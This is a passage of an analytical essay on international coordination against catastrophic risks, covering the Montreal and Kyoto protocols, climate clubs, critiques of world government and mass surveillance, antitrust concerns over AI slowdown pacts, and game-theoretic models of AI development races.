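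By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Barrett's chapter for the task force attributes this to both the fund, which ensured that poor countries would not lose by joining, and the trade ban, which meant that they would lose by staying out. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (Góis, Santos and colleagues, 2019) supports using both rewards and penalties, though it models a different kind of dilemma. In its computer model, rewards worked best when few players were cooperating, and penalties were better at keeping cooperation high once it had started.

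The ozone treaty was also an easier case than most. Depletion harms every country, the benefits of stopping it were large, and substitutes were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market for the one they lost. Barrett himself calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. We can't tell from one treaty how much of its success came from good design and how much from an easy problem. But Barrett and Dannenberg cite a statistical study in which early adoption by some countries led others to adopt the treaty, which is consistent with a tipping point.

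#### The missing CFC-11

The protocol required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 for ordinary uses by 2010. Old foam and equipment would still leak the gas, but emissions should have fallen each year. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that yearly emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012, an increase that almost certainly came from illegal production.

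Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Nobody has located the source of the rest. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

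The Montreal Protocol held up well after factories in China violated its ban on CFC-11. But its ban on trade with non-members did not deter the factories, because China was a member in good standing. The protocol binds governments and depends on each of them to control its own companies. Outsiders could expose the violation because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, where scientists were already measuring it. Exposing it still took more than five years. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but a laboratory working secretly on a dangerous virus leaves no such trace, and five years could be far too long to find it.

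### What Kyoto lacked

Governments tried simple pledges on climate change before they tried a treaty with binding limits. A conference in Toronto in 1988 called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Since the target was global, no country was responsible for it. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut its own emissions by 20%, and all failed. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32%.

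The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries individual emissions limits for 2008 to 2012, which together required a cut of about 5%. Barrett argues that a climate treaty must simultaneously get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behaviour substantially. He thinks Kyoto did none of these.

The United States stayed out and faced no penalty. China and India joined, but the treaty did not limit their emissions. Russia received an allowance so generous that it had a surplus to sell. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 30% above this target. It later withdrew.

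The Kyoto Protocol had a penalty for countries that missed their targets. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the following period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand a looser one to offset the penalty. It could also miss the next target and carry the debt forward again. The penalty was also not legally binding. The parties could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but this would have changed the price of permits and harmed some of the countries that had complied.

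Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that might decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The injured party could punish the offender directly, and it gained by doing so. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can withhold it from the other, but no country can withhold a stable climate from just the one that cheats.

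Adding stronger penalties to Kyoto might not have helped, because countries that fear a penalty can demand weaker targets or refuse to join. Barrett proposed separate agreements for different gases and industries, each with whatever enforcement suited it. He suggested that a treaty like the Montreal Protocol could control some industrial gases better than Kyoto did. In 2016 the Montreal parties agreed to phase down one group of these gases, the hydrofluorocarbons. This is good evidence for his approach, although hydrofluorocarbons are much easier to replace than coal and oil.

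The Paris Agreement went back to voluntary pledges. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory game in which Barrett and a colleague tested the agreement's design. When players could name and shame one another, they set a higher common goal and made larger pledges but contributed barely more than players who could not.

### Climate clubs

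In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a bolder use of trade: a "climate club" whose members adopt a common carbon tax and put a tariff on imports from every country that stays out. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so it doesn't have to match the emissions from making each product. In Nordhaus's computer model, the number of countries that join ranges from none to all, depending on the levels of the tax and the tariff.

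This differs from a border charge that only makes importers pay the carbon price that domestic firms already pay, such as the one the European Union began to apply in 2026. Such a charge protects domestic firms and reduces leakage, but a country can still benefit from other countries' emission cuts without making its own.

Barrett and Dannenberg mainly object that Nordhaus assumes all countries have agreed in advance not to retaliate against the club. They don't find this believable, because a country facing tariffs does better by imposing its own in return. Retaliation raises the tipping point and can turn the situation back into a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody joins. They add that Nordhaus's algorithm produces a single result, so it doesn't show how hard it might be for real countries to reach the good outcome when a bad one is also stable.

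They tested the danger with groups of five students, who could earn money from "trade" and from contributing to a public good, although the instructions used neither term. A group could keep the two separate or link them, so that contributors and non-contributors lost their gains from trade with each other. In some groups, any one player could impose the link. In others, linking required votes from three or four players, depending on the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute. Each version had 20 groups.

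| | One player could impose the link | The link needed enough committed votes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gains from trade** | 19 groups tried it, 15 succeeded | 19 tried it, almost all succeeded |
| **Small gains from trade** | All 20 tried it, fewer than half succeeded | 15 tried it and succeeded |

When one player could impose the link, groups tried it sooner but failed more often. Requiring committed votes made groups slower to start but left them better off overall. This favours a negotiated treaty with a threshold over a few countries imposing tariffs and hoping that others follow. However, the students all had identical payoffs and did not face the domestic pressures that governments do, such as those from an oil industry or an election.

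A club also needs legitimacy. Barrett asks who should decide what a country owes, and how severely the others may punish it for refusing. Countries that consider the demand unfair may start a trade war even if it costs them more than joining would. Poor countries have an obvious complaint if rich ones, which caused most of the past emissions, use tariffs to force them to pay for expensive energy.

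Gersbach and colleagues suggest a gentler arrangement, in which each member pays a deposit into a common fund and gets money back each year in proportion to its emission cuts. In the 100-party example, a deposit of more than 9 would deter a member from acting if it would lose the whole sum by doing so. The others could punish a cheat without endangering themselves or giving up trade, because they would already hold its money. Gersbach and colleagues estimate that a fund of less than 0.5% of world output could sustain a treaty with modest targets among all countries.

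But the fund can only deter violations by states that have paid a deposit. A reckless state that sees the deposit as a bad bargain can decline to join.

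## The case against strong global governance

An institution that could force a reckless state to obey a common rule could force any other state to obey it too. Critics of strong global governance worry that such an institution could go wrong and that nobody outside it would have the power to correct it.

### How tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan argues against strong global governance in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, police terror and control of the economy. In the twentieth century they killed over 100 million civilians. Caplan asks why the worst of them didn't last longer.

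Misery did not bring down the regimes of Stalin, Mao or Hitler. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and both men held power until they died. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed him. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened when new leaders were no longer willing to accept the loss of life and wealth that the old policies caused.

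Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries did much to change those leaders' minds. Officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and the most senior officials could see this most clearly. A regime could isolate itself, as North Korea has, but it would then stop learning from other societies and might eventually become weak enough for them to overthrow it. A totalitarian regime therefore has to choose between exposing its future leaders to outside ideas and falling behind its rivals.

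A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no freer country to compare it with. Somin (2017) points out in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people also could not "vote with their feet" by leaving, because the government would rule everywhere.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make a tyranny last longer, since past tyrannies already kept the public in fear. They were vulnerable to secret sceptics who rose through the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify these sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

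Bryan Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if that number falls to one.

Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork and that history offers few cases. North Korea has survived since 1948, for most of that time beside a much richer South Korea, so having a free neighbour does not reliably end tyranny. The military part of his argument seems stronger, because foreign armies ended Nazi rule and there would be no foreign armies under a world state.

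Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but he worries that it might later decay into totalitarianism, with no free country left outside it.

### Surveillance and capture

Bostrom shares some of these worries. He calls a world government a potential "single point of failure", because if a harmful ideology or special interest group captured it, people might never get to try an alternative. Global governance could also reduce useful competition between states. It would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, so people might consider it less legitimate and struggle more to keep it working in their interest.

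In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines a technology that would let almost anyone destroy a city. To stop every attempt, governments might need what he calls a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would look for suspicious behaviour, and officers would decide whether to intervene. Bostrom says the tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

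A system that recorded everything people did could help a despot prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People who knew they were being recorded might also become more cautious and conventional.

Even an honest government could harm many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that if a few cities were destroyed, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, there would be about 8,000 plotters worldwide, and locking them all up at that ratio would also imprison about 800,000 innocent people. That might still be better than losing thousands of cities. But governments might have to keep the details of the technology secret, and the public would then struggle to check whether the threat justified the arrests.

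Governments could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on.

### Would a world government use its power well?

Even if a world government never became a tyranny, it might still fail to prevent catastrophes. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the power to solve a problem doesn't give a government a reason to do so. Most states could tax carbon emissions, for example, but many subsidise fossil fuels because the subsidies are worth a great deal to a few companies and cost each taxpayer little.

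This problem could be worse in a larger state. An $8 billion subsidy costs each person $100 in a country of 80 million but only $1 in a world of 8 billion, so voters would have even less reason to object. Somin similarly expects a world government to worsen voter ignorance.

The essay also argues that a global surveillance state would want dangerous technologies for itself, because it would need powerful weapons to keep control, and that it might suppress any invention that threatened its position, including useful defences. Bostrom's proposal leaves room for such weapons, since he suggests that a global institution might keep some nuclear arms. He also concedes in a note that stronger policing or global governance could in theory make civilisation more vulnerable.

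The essay's alternative is faster and broader innovation. If researchers made every discovery twice as quickly, the time between a new virus and its vaccine would halve. But this doesn't help if the danger strikes immediately or if no defence is possible. The essay's argument about governments' incentives is more convincing.

One commenter on the forum objects that the essay treats Bostrom as an advocate of policies he only analyses. The objection is largely fair, since Bostrom gives no overall verdict on those policies. The essay accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk without major drawbacks.

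The economist Robin Hanson made a broader criticism of an early version of Bostrom's paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) says that anyone looking for neglected benefits of governance should also look for neglected dangers. Bostrom had mostly passed over the dangers, partly because he considered them well known. Hanson also cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law", and worries that planning around extreme scenarios could lead to poor policy.

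Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive over time. The lack of such data is only weak evidence against Bostrom, whose argument is about a discovery that could break with past trends. But Hanson is right that extreme scenarios can favour either side. He does not oppose governance in general and thinks improving it should be a priority.

### When restraint is a cartel

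Competing firms face a prisoner's dilemma over prices. A binding agreement not to undercut one another would solve it at their customers' expense, which is why many countries ban cartels. A safety pact can look the same to the firms that join it, because they also agree to do less of something profitable, but a genuine safety pact protects outsiders rather than harming them.

This became a practical question in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", a moat being whatever keeps a business's competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had sought to put an exemption in a defence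 bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

A coordinated slowdown could benefit the market leader. If a company is a year ahead and everyone stops for two years, it is still a year ahead, and it hasn't had to spend money defending its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this kind of objection to Amodei's plan. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise any that got in its way.

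The plan included independent evaluators working inside each company. Karpf predicts that if they earned a fifth of what the company's own staff did, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Banks also have supervisors in their offices, but those supervisors have government authority.

Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies seeking safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust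 lawsuit claiming that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

A company's willingness to accept a limit on everyone is therefore poor evidence that the limit would make the world safer, though the fact that the company would profit from it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether such agreements needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from regulators. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected that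 defence.

The companies' best reply is that they may not need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already allows this in several ways, with varying degrees of oversight. These options seem most promising for activities such as sharing test results. An agreement to delay products is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and even a lawful one would not bind companies that refused to join.

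The cartel objection is strongest against letting companies set their own pace, and it can support public regulation. One of the Chamber's experts says the major developers have shown they lack the right incentives, and calls for regulation in advance. But states can also act like incumbent companies. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, and its other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. A treaty on some new technology could similarly protect the lead of the countries that wrote it.

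### Comparing the risks

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a defence of world government, Hughes (2008) accepts that government has risks but replies that anarchy does too. A simple calculation can compare the two sets of risks.

Let *c* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe without a global institution. The institution removes a share *s* of that danger, but adds a yearly chance *q* of lasting oppression. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the institution is worth having when

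*cs* > *q*.

The figures below are only illustrative, though two are based on published guesses. Caplan's 25% for a world with one country is about 0.03% a year if spread evenly over 1,000 years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six (cited in Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*), which is close to 0.2% a year.

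| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Share the institution removes | Yearly chance of oppression it adds | Chance of either within 100 years, without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Half | 0.03% | 18% | 12% |
| 0.2% | A tenth | 0.03% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.2% | Half | 0.3% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.02% | Half | 0.03% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.02% | All | 0.03% | 2% | 3% |

In the first row, the institution is worth having, and it would be as long as it removed more than 15% of the danger. But if the danger is ten times smaller, the institution makes things worse even if it works perfectly.

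Whether strong global governance is worth the risk depends mostly on the yearly chances of catastrophe and oppression, because estimates of either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Caplan estimates that lasting tyranny is 250 times more likely in a world with one country than in a world that keeps as many as it has now. The institution's effectiveness matters less, because one that already removes half the danger can at most double its benefit.

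Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he thinks people tend to exaggerate the danger of doom, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated". Someone who agrees with Ord about that danger could accept Caplan's 25% estimate of the risk of totalitarianism and still favour a world government.

But the two outcomes may not be equally bad. Civilisation might recover from some of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, and Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism could be worse than extinction. If lasting oppression were three times as bad as the catastrophe, the institution in the first row would have to remove 45% of the danger to be worthwhile.

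Oppression can also make catastrophes more likely. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a disaster can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A global institution that became totalitarian might therefore lose much of its ability to foresee the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

### Limiting the institution's power

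An institution with only the narrow power that Bostrom's argument requires should be less likely to become oppressive than a full world government.

Caplan argues that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running a great deal of domestic policy, because environmental policy affects so much of the economy.

How much power a global institution needs depends on the danger. To control nuclear weapons, inspectors need access to military sites and enrichment plants, but they don't need to watch people at home. Governments can penalise polluters after the fact, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up. But if anyone could make a deadly virus in a kitchen, preventing it might require watching every kitchen. Bostrom's argument for surveillance is strongest in this last case, which is also where a promise to keep the institution's powers narrow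 is least reassuring.

Another safeguard is to divide control. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler describe, proposes that states place their most destructive weapons under controls that require several separate authorities to agree. This would not require a world state. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which the system could operate only with permission from several independent parties.

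Suppose five independent bodies must all agree, and each would go along with an abuse of power 10% of the time. All five would agree to an abuse only once in 100,000 cases. But if each would approve a justified emergency measure 95% of the time, together they would block 23% of such measures. Adding more bodies makes abuse rarer but also blocks more justified measures. The protection also disappears if one party or ideology captures all five, which is the situation critics fear most.

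### If some world order is coming anyway

Refusing to build a powerful institution may not keep one from being built. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned surveillance project, started at a calm time, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse project during a crisis.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a crisis will lead governments to rush into such a project, and a 20% chance that the rushed project will end in lasting oppression. The overall risk of lasting oppression is then 6%. A careful project with a 3% risk would be safer, as long as it replaced the rushed one.

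Even if a surveillance system were built carefully, frightened governments might remove its safeguards in a later crisis, and they would already have the cameras and staff. Anyone who wants to build such a system can also claim, much like Glover's weapons scientist, that somebody worse would otherwise do it.

Jebari and Adler go further and argue that some system of world governance is likely to emerge, probably within a few centuries. They draw on several theories of international relations. Alexander Wendt, for example, thinks that people and states will keep struggling for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it, perhaps in about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, democracy and international institutions to strengthen one another until war between states becomes practically impossible. World trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022.

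If they are right, people should worry less about whether to have a world system and more about what kind to have. But the prediction covers everything from a world state with a monopoly on force to a union of states as closely connected as the European Union. Caplan's argument is much weaker against a loose union, because its members could still provide refuge and set an example for one another.

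The prediction is also uncertain, because fifty years of growing trade are weak evidence about the next 200. John Mearsheimer, who expects states to go on competing for power, argues that international institutions mostly serve the interests of powerful states. He also argues that oceans prevent any one state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler reply that ships, satellites and cyberweapons have made distance less of an obstacle. If so, these technologies have also made it easier for one state to impose a world order by force.

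Even if a world system is inevitable, its timing matters. Delay prolongs the danger of great-power war, but it also gives people more time to test safeguards on smaller institutions. Jebari and Adler count stability as an advantage, because a system that collapsed after a few centuries would not protect humanity for long. They do not discuss tyranny, which the same stability could make permanent.

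## Is fear of a shared catastrophe enough?

A powerful global institution would be unnecessary if the people taking a risk were frightened enough to stop on their own. In the 100-party example, each party gained 10 in exchange for a 1% chance of losing 100. A party that stood to lose more than 1,000 would have held back without being asked. A disaster that kills everyone also kills whoever caused it, so self-interest may already favour caution. The parties would then need only good information about the danger, or trust in one another.

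### From arms race to suicide race

Katja Grace argues for something close to this in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. People often call AI development an arms race and infer that each side must build quickly because the other will. Grace compares three games to see when that inference holds.

In the arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons, and a side that ends up with more weapons takes 10 from the other. In the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if anyone builds, so both sides lose 10 and each builder loses another 1. In the last game, building brings a 50% chance of destruction, and if the world survives, a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, as in the arms race.

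| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One builds (builder, other) | 9, −10 | −11, −10 | −1, −10 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −11, −11 | −6, −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side builds regardless of what the other does. In the suicide race, building is always a mistake, even if the other side is already building. With a 50% chance of destruction, the race is an assurance game, in which each side does best to build if the other builds and to hold back if the other holds back.

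The chance of destruction, *p*, determines which game the two sides are playing. A lone builder expects 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. If one side is building, the other expects −1 − 10*p* from building too and −10 from holding back, so building is better when *p* is below 90%. The two sides are in an assurance game when *p* is between those two figures. Grace made up the payoffs, and points out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. Heavier losses would lower the 45% threshold but leave the 90% threshold unchanged, because a second builder adds nothing to the danger.

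A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule for the lower threshold. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster, a side prefers a mutual pause to building alone when the chance of disaster is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side that builds alone can't lose, but it does affect how sure each side needs to be that the other will pause.

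### One race at three levels of fear

Suppose two parties are competing for a lead worth 100, which one can gain only at the other's expense. Racing adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would hit both, or 5 points if the rival is already racing. If both race, neither gets the lead and the chance of disaster is 15%. The table shows what each party can expect, depending on how much the disaster would harm it.

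| Cost of disaster to each party | Neither races | One races (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0, 0 | 60, −140 | −60, −60 |
| 1,500 | 0, 0 | −50, −250 | −225, −225 |
| 3,000 | 0, 0 | −200, −400 | −450, −450 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is set at 400, each party does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Telling them that racing is dangerous won't help, because they have already taken the danger into account. An appeal for restraint would have to make them care more about others. A party would have to weigh its rival's losses at 43% of its own to be indifferent about racing when the rival holds back, and at more than 67% to hold back when the rival races. Few companies or governments care that much about a competitor.

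At 1,500, each party does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Exhortation could work here if it came with a credible public commitment, or anything else that made each party more confident that the other would hold back. But a party that is certain its rival will race does better to race too, although this only reduces its loss from 250 to 225.

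At 3,000, each party holds back whatever the other does, and only a mistake could make it race. Suppose a party mistakenly thought that racing added 2 points to the danger, or 1 point if its rival was also racing. It would then expect to gain 40 by racing alone, and would race whatever its rival did. A warning backed by good evidence could stop it from racing without changing anyone's rewards.

Fear can be enough, but a party's loss from the disaster must be more than ten times the value of the prize before it will consider holding back, and more than twenty times before it will hold back even if its rival races. Those multiples depend on how much danger each party adds. If a second racer added no danger, a party whose rival was racing would still gain by racing too, however terrible the disaster was.

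### When the size of the disaster drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of that last case, which first appeared in December 2025. Two players are developing a powerful AI worth *V*. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost *I* and takes the whole prize if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

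- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading therefore beats following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the system is 90% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each player 1,500. The leader expects −70 and the follower −150, so each player wants to go first, although both would get zero if nobody deployed. If a disaster would instead cost each player 15,000, the leader expects −1,420 and the follower −1,500, so leading is still better by 80.

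Fear can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system is 90% safe but its rival's would be only 85% safe, the payoff from following becomes −225 and the advantage of leading grows to 155. Tan calls the extra 75 a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the severity of the disaster, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to lead. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

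Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits can survive because its enemy fears retaliation. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* draws the same contrast for general readers.

The algebra is right, but the comparison leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys. A player in the model can only lead or follow, and both roles carry the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, waiting is worth zero instead of −150, and the size of the loss from disaster matters again. Tan largely accepts this. In an earlier RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from disaster would exceed the first mover's gain. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while the suicide region applies once a race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. Tan's analysis therefore covers only the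 part of an assurance game in which trust has already failed.

Even there, the second racer may be able to reduce the danger. In one of Grace's spreadsheet models, the rival puts everything into speed. An unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who works only on safety gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half that work also makes the rival's AI safer. With the values Grace chose, the player should go as slowly as possible, even though the rival is somewhat more likely to waste a good outcome. In practice, this depends on whether a reckless rival would use someone else's safety research.

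Tan concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and that governments should change the payoffs instead. One option is for the leader to post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without a safety certificate. In Tan's calculation, the right penalty is twice the loss each player would suffer in a disaster, or 3,000 in this example. Tan admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller sums would still help. The other option is to share the prize. In this example, if the follower were guaranteed about 48% of it, the players would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. But a winner who dominated the world might not keep such a promise.

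### More rivals and more information

The players in Tan's model choose when to deploy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) instead models how much safety each team will give up to win.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

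If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut, and beating a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. These effects balance when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety, and a large μ means more, because a team that is far behind in skill can't catch up by skimping.

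Here is the chance of disaster when μ is 2, which means the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

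The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge have neither reason to cut safety. The number of teams also matters a great deal, although extra teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that has cut safety drastically to compete.

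Every team in this model would suffer in the disaster, yet many still take risks that could cause it. Fear restrains them much more when they don't mind losing to one another. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Their advice about secrecy is less well supported, because a later paper, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, finds that public knowledge of capabilities makes the parties better off when the race is less decisive.

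### When firms can watch and respond

The teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't slow down when a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of 1. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing how much capability the world can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

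There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk per year stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Before a disaster, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

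Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are both at the safety threshold advance together, only as fast as safety does. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader can wait for it. Which pattern can last depends on the "effective hazard", the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the safety threshold as attractive as it is under the actual risk.

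The last column below uses illustrative figures in which α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

| Effective hazard | What can last | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because both prefer racing together to pacing together. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster, and they value that more than avoiding the danger. They would count a 4% yearly risk of a disaster that kills billions only as a 4% yearly risk of losing their business. Neither trust nor better information would make them stop, because the harm that should stop them falls on other people.

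Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to race regardless. Calls for caution are most likely to work in this range. Above the upper cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. It gives up 10 percentage points a year of profit growth but avoids a larger risk. It can reduce that risk alone because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm.

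The danger therefore deters these firms, unlike Tan's players, because a firm that slows down can reduce the risk and its rival can respond. Patience and faster safety research both help. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 4%. But even when the danger is great, pacing doesn't guarantee caution from every starting point. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader keeps racing.

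#### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more advanced systems in-house than the ones they sell. To reflect this, another version of the model keeps a firm's progress hidden until the firm deploys the result after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks an understanding with its rival can then build a lead before the rival notices.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any delay. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. In between, as long as the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, suppose the yearly risk is constant once firms pass the safety threshold, and firms discount future profits at 12% a year. Pacing then survives a delay of up to about a year and a half if the risk is 5.5%, and more than eight years if it is 7.5%.

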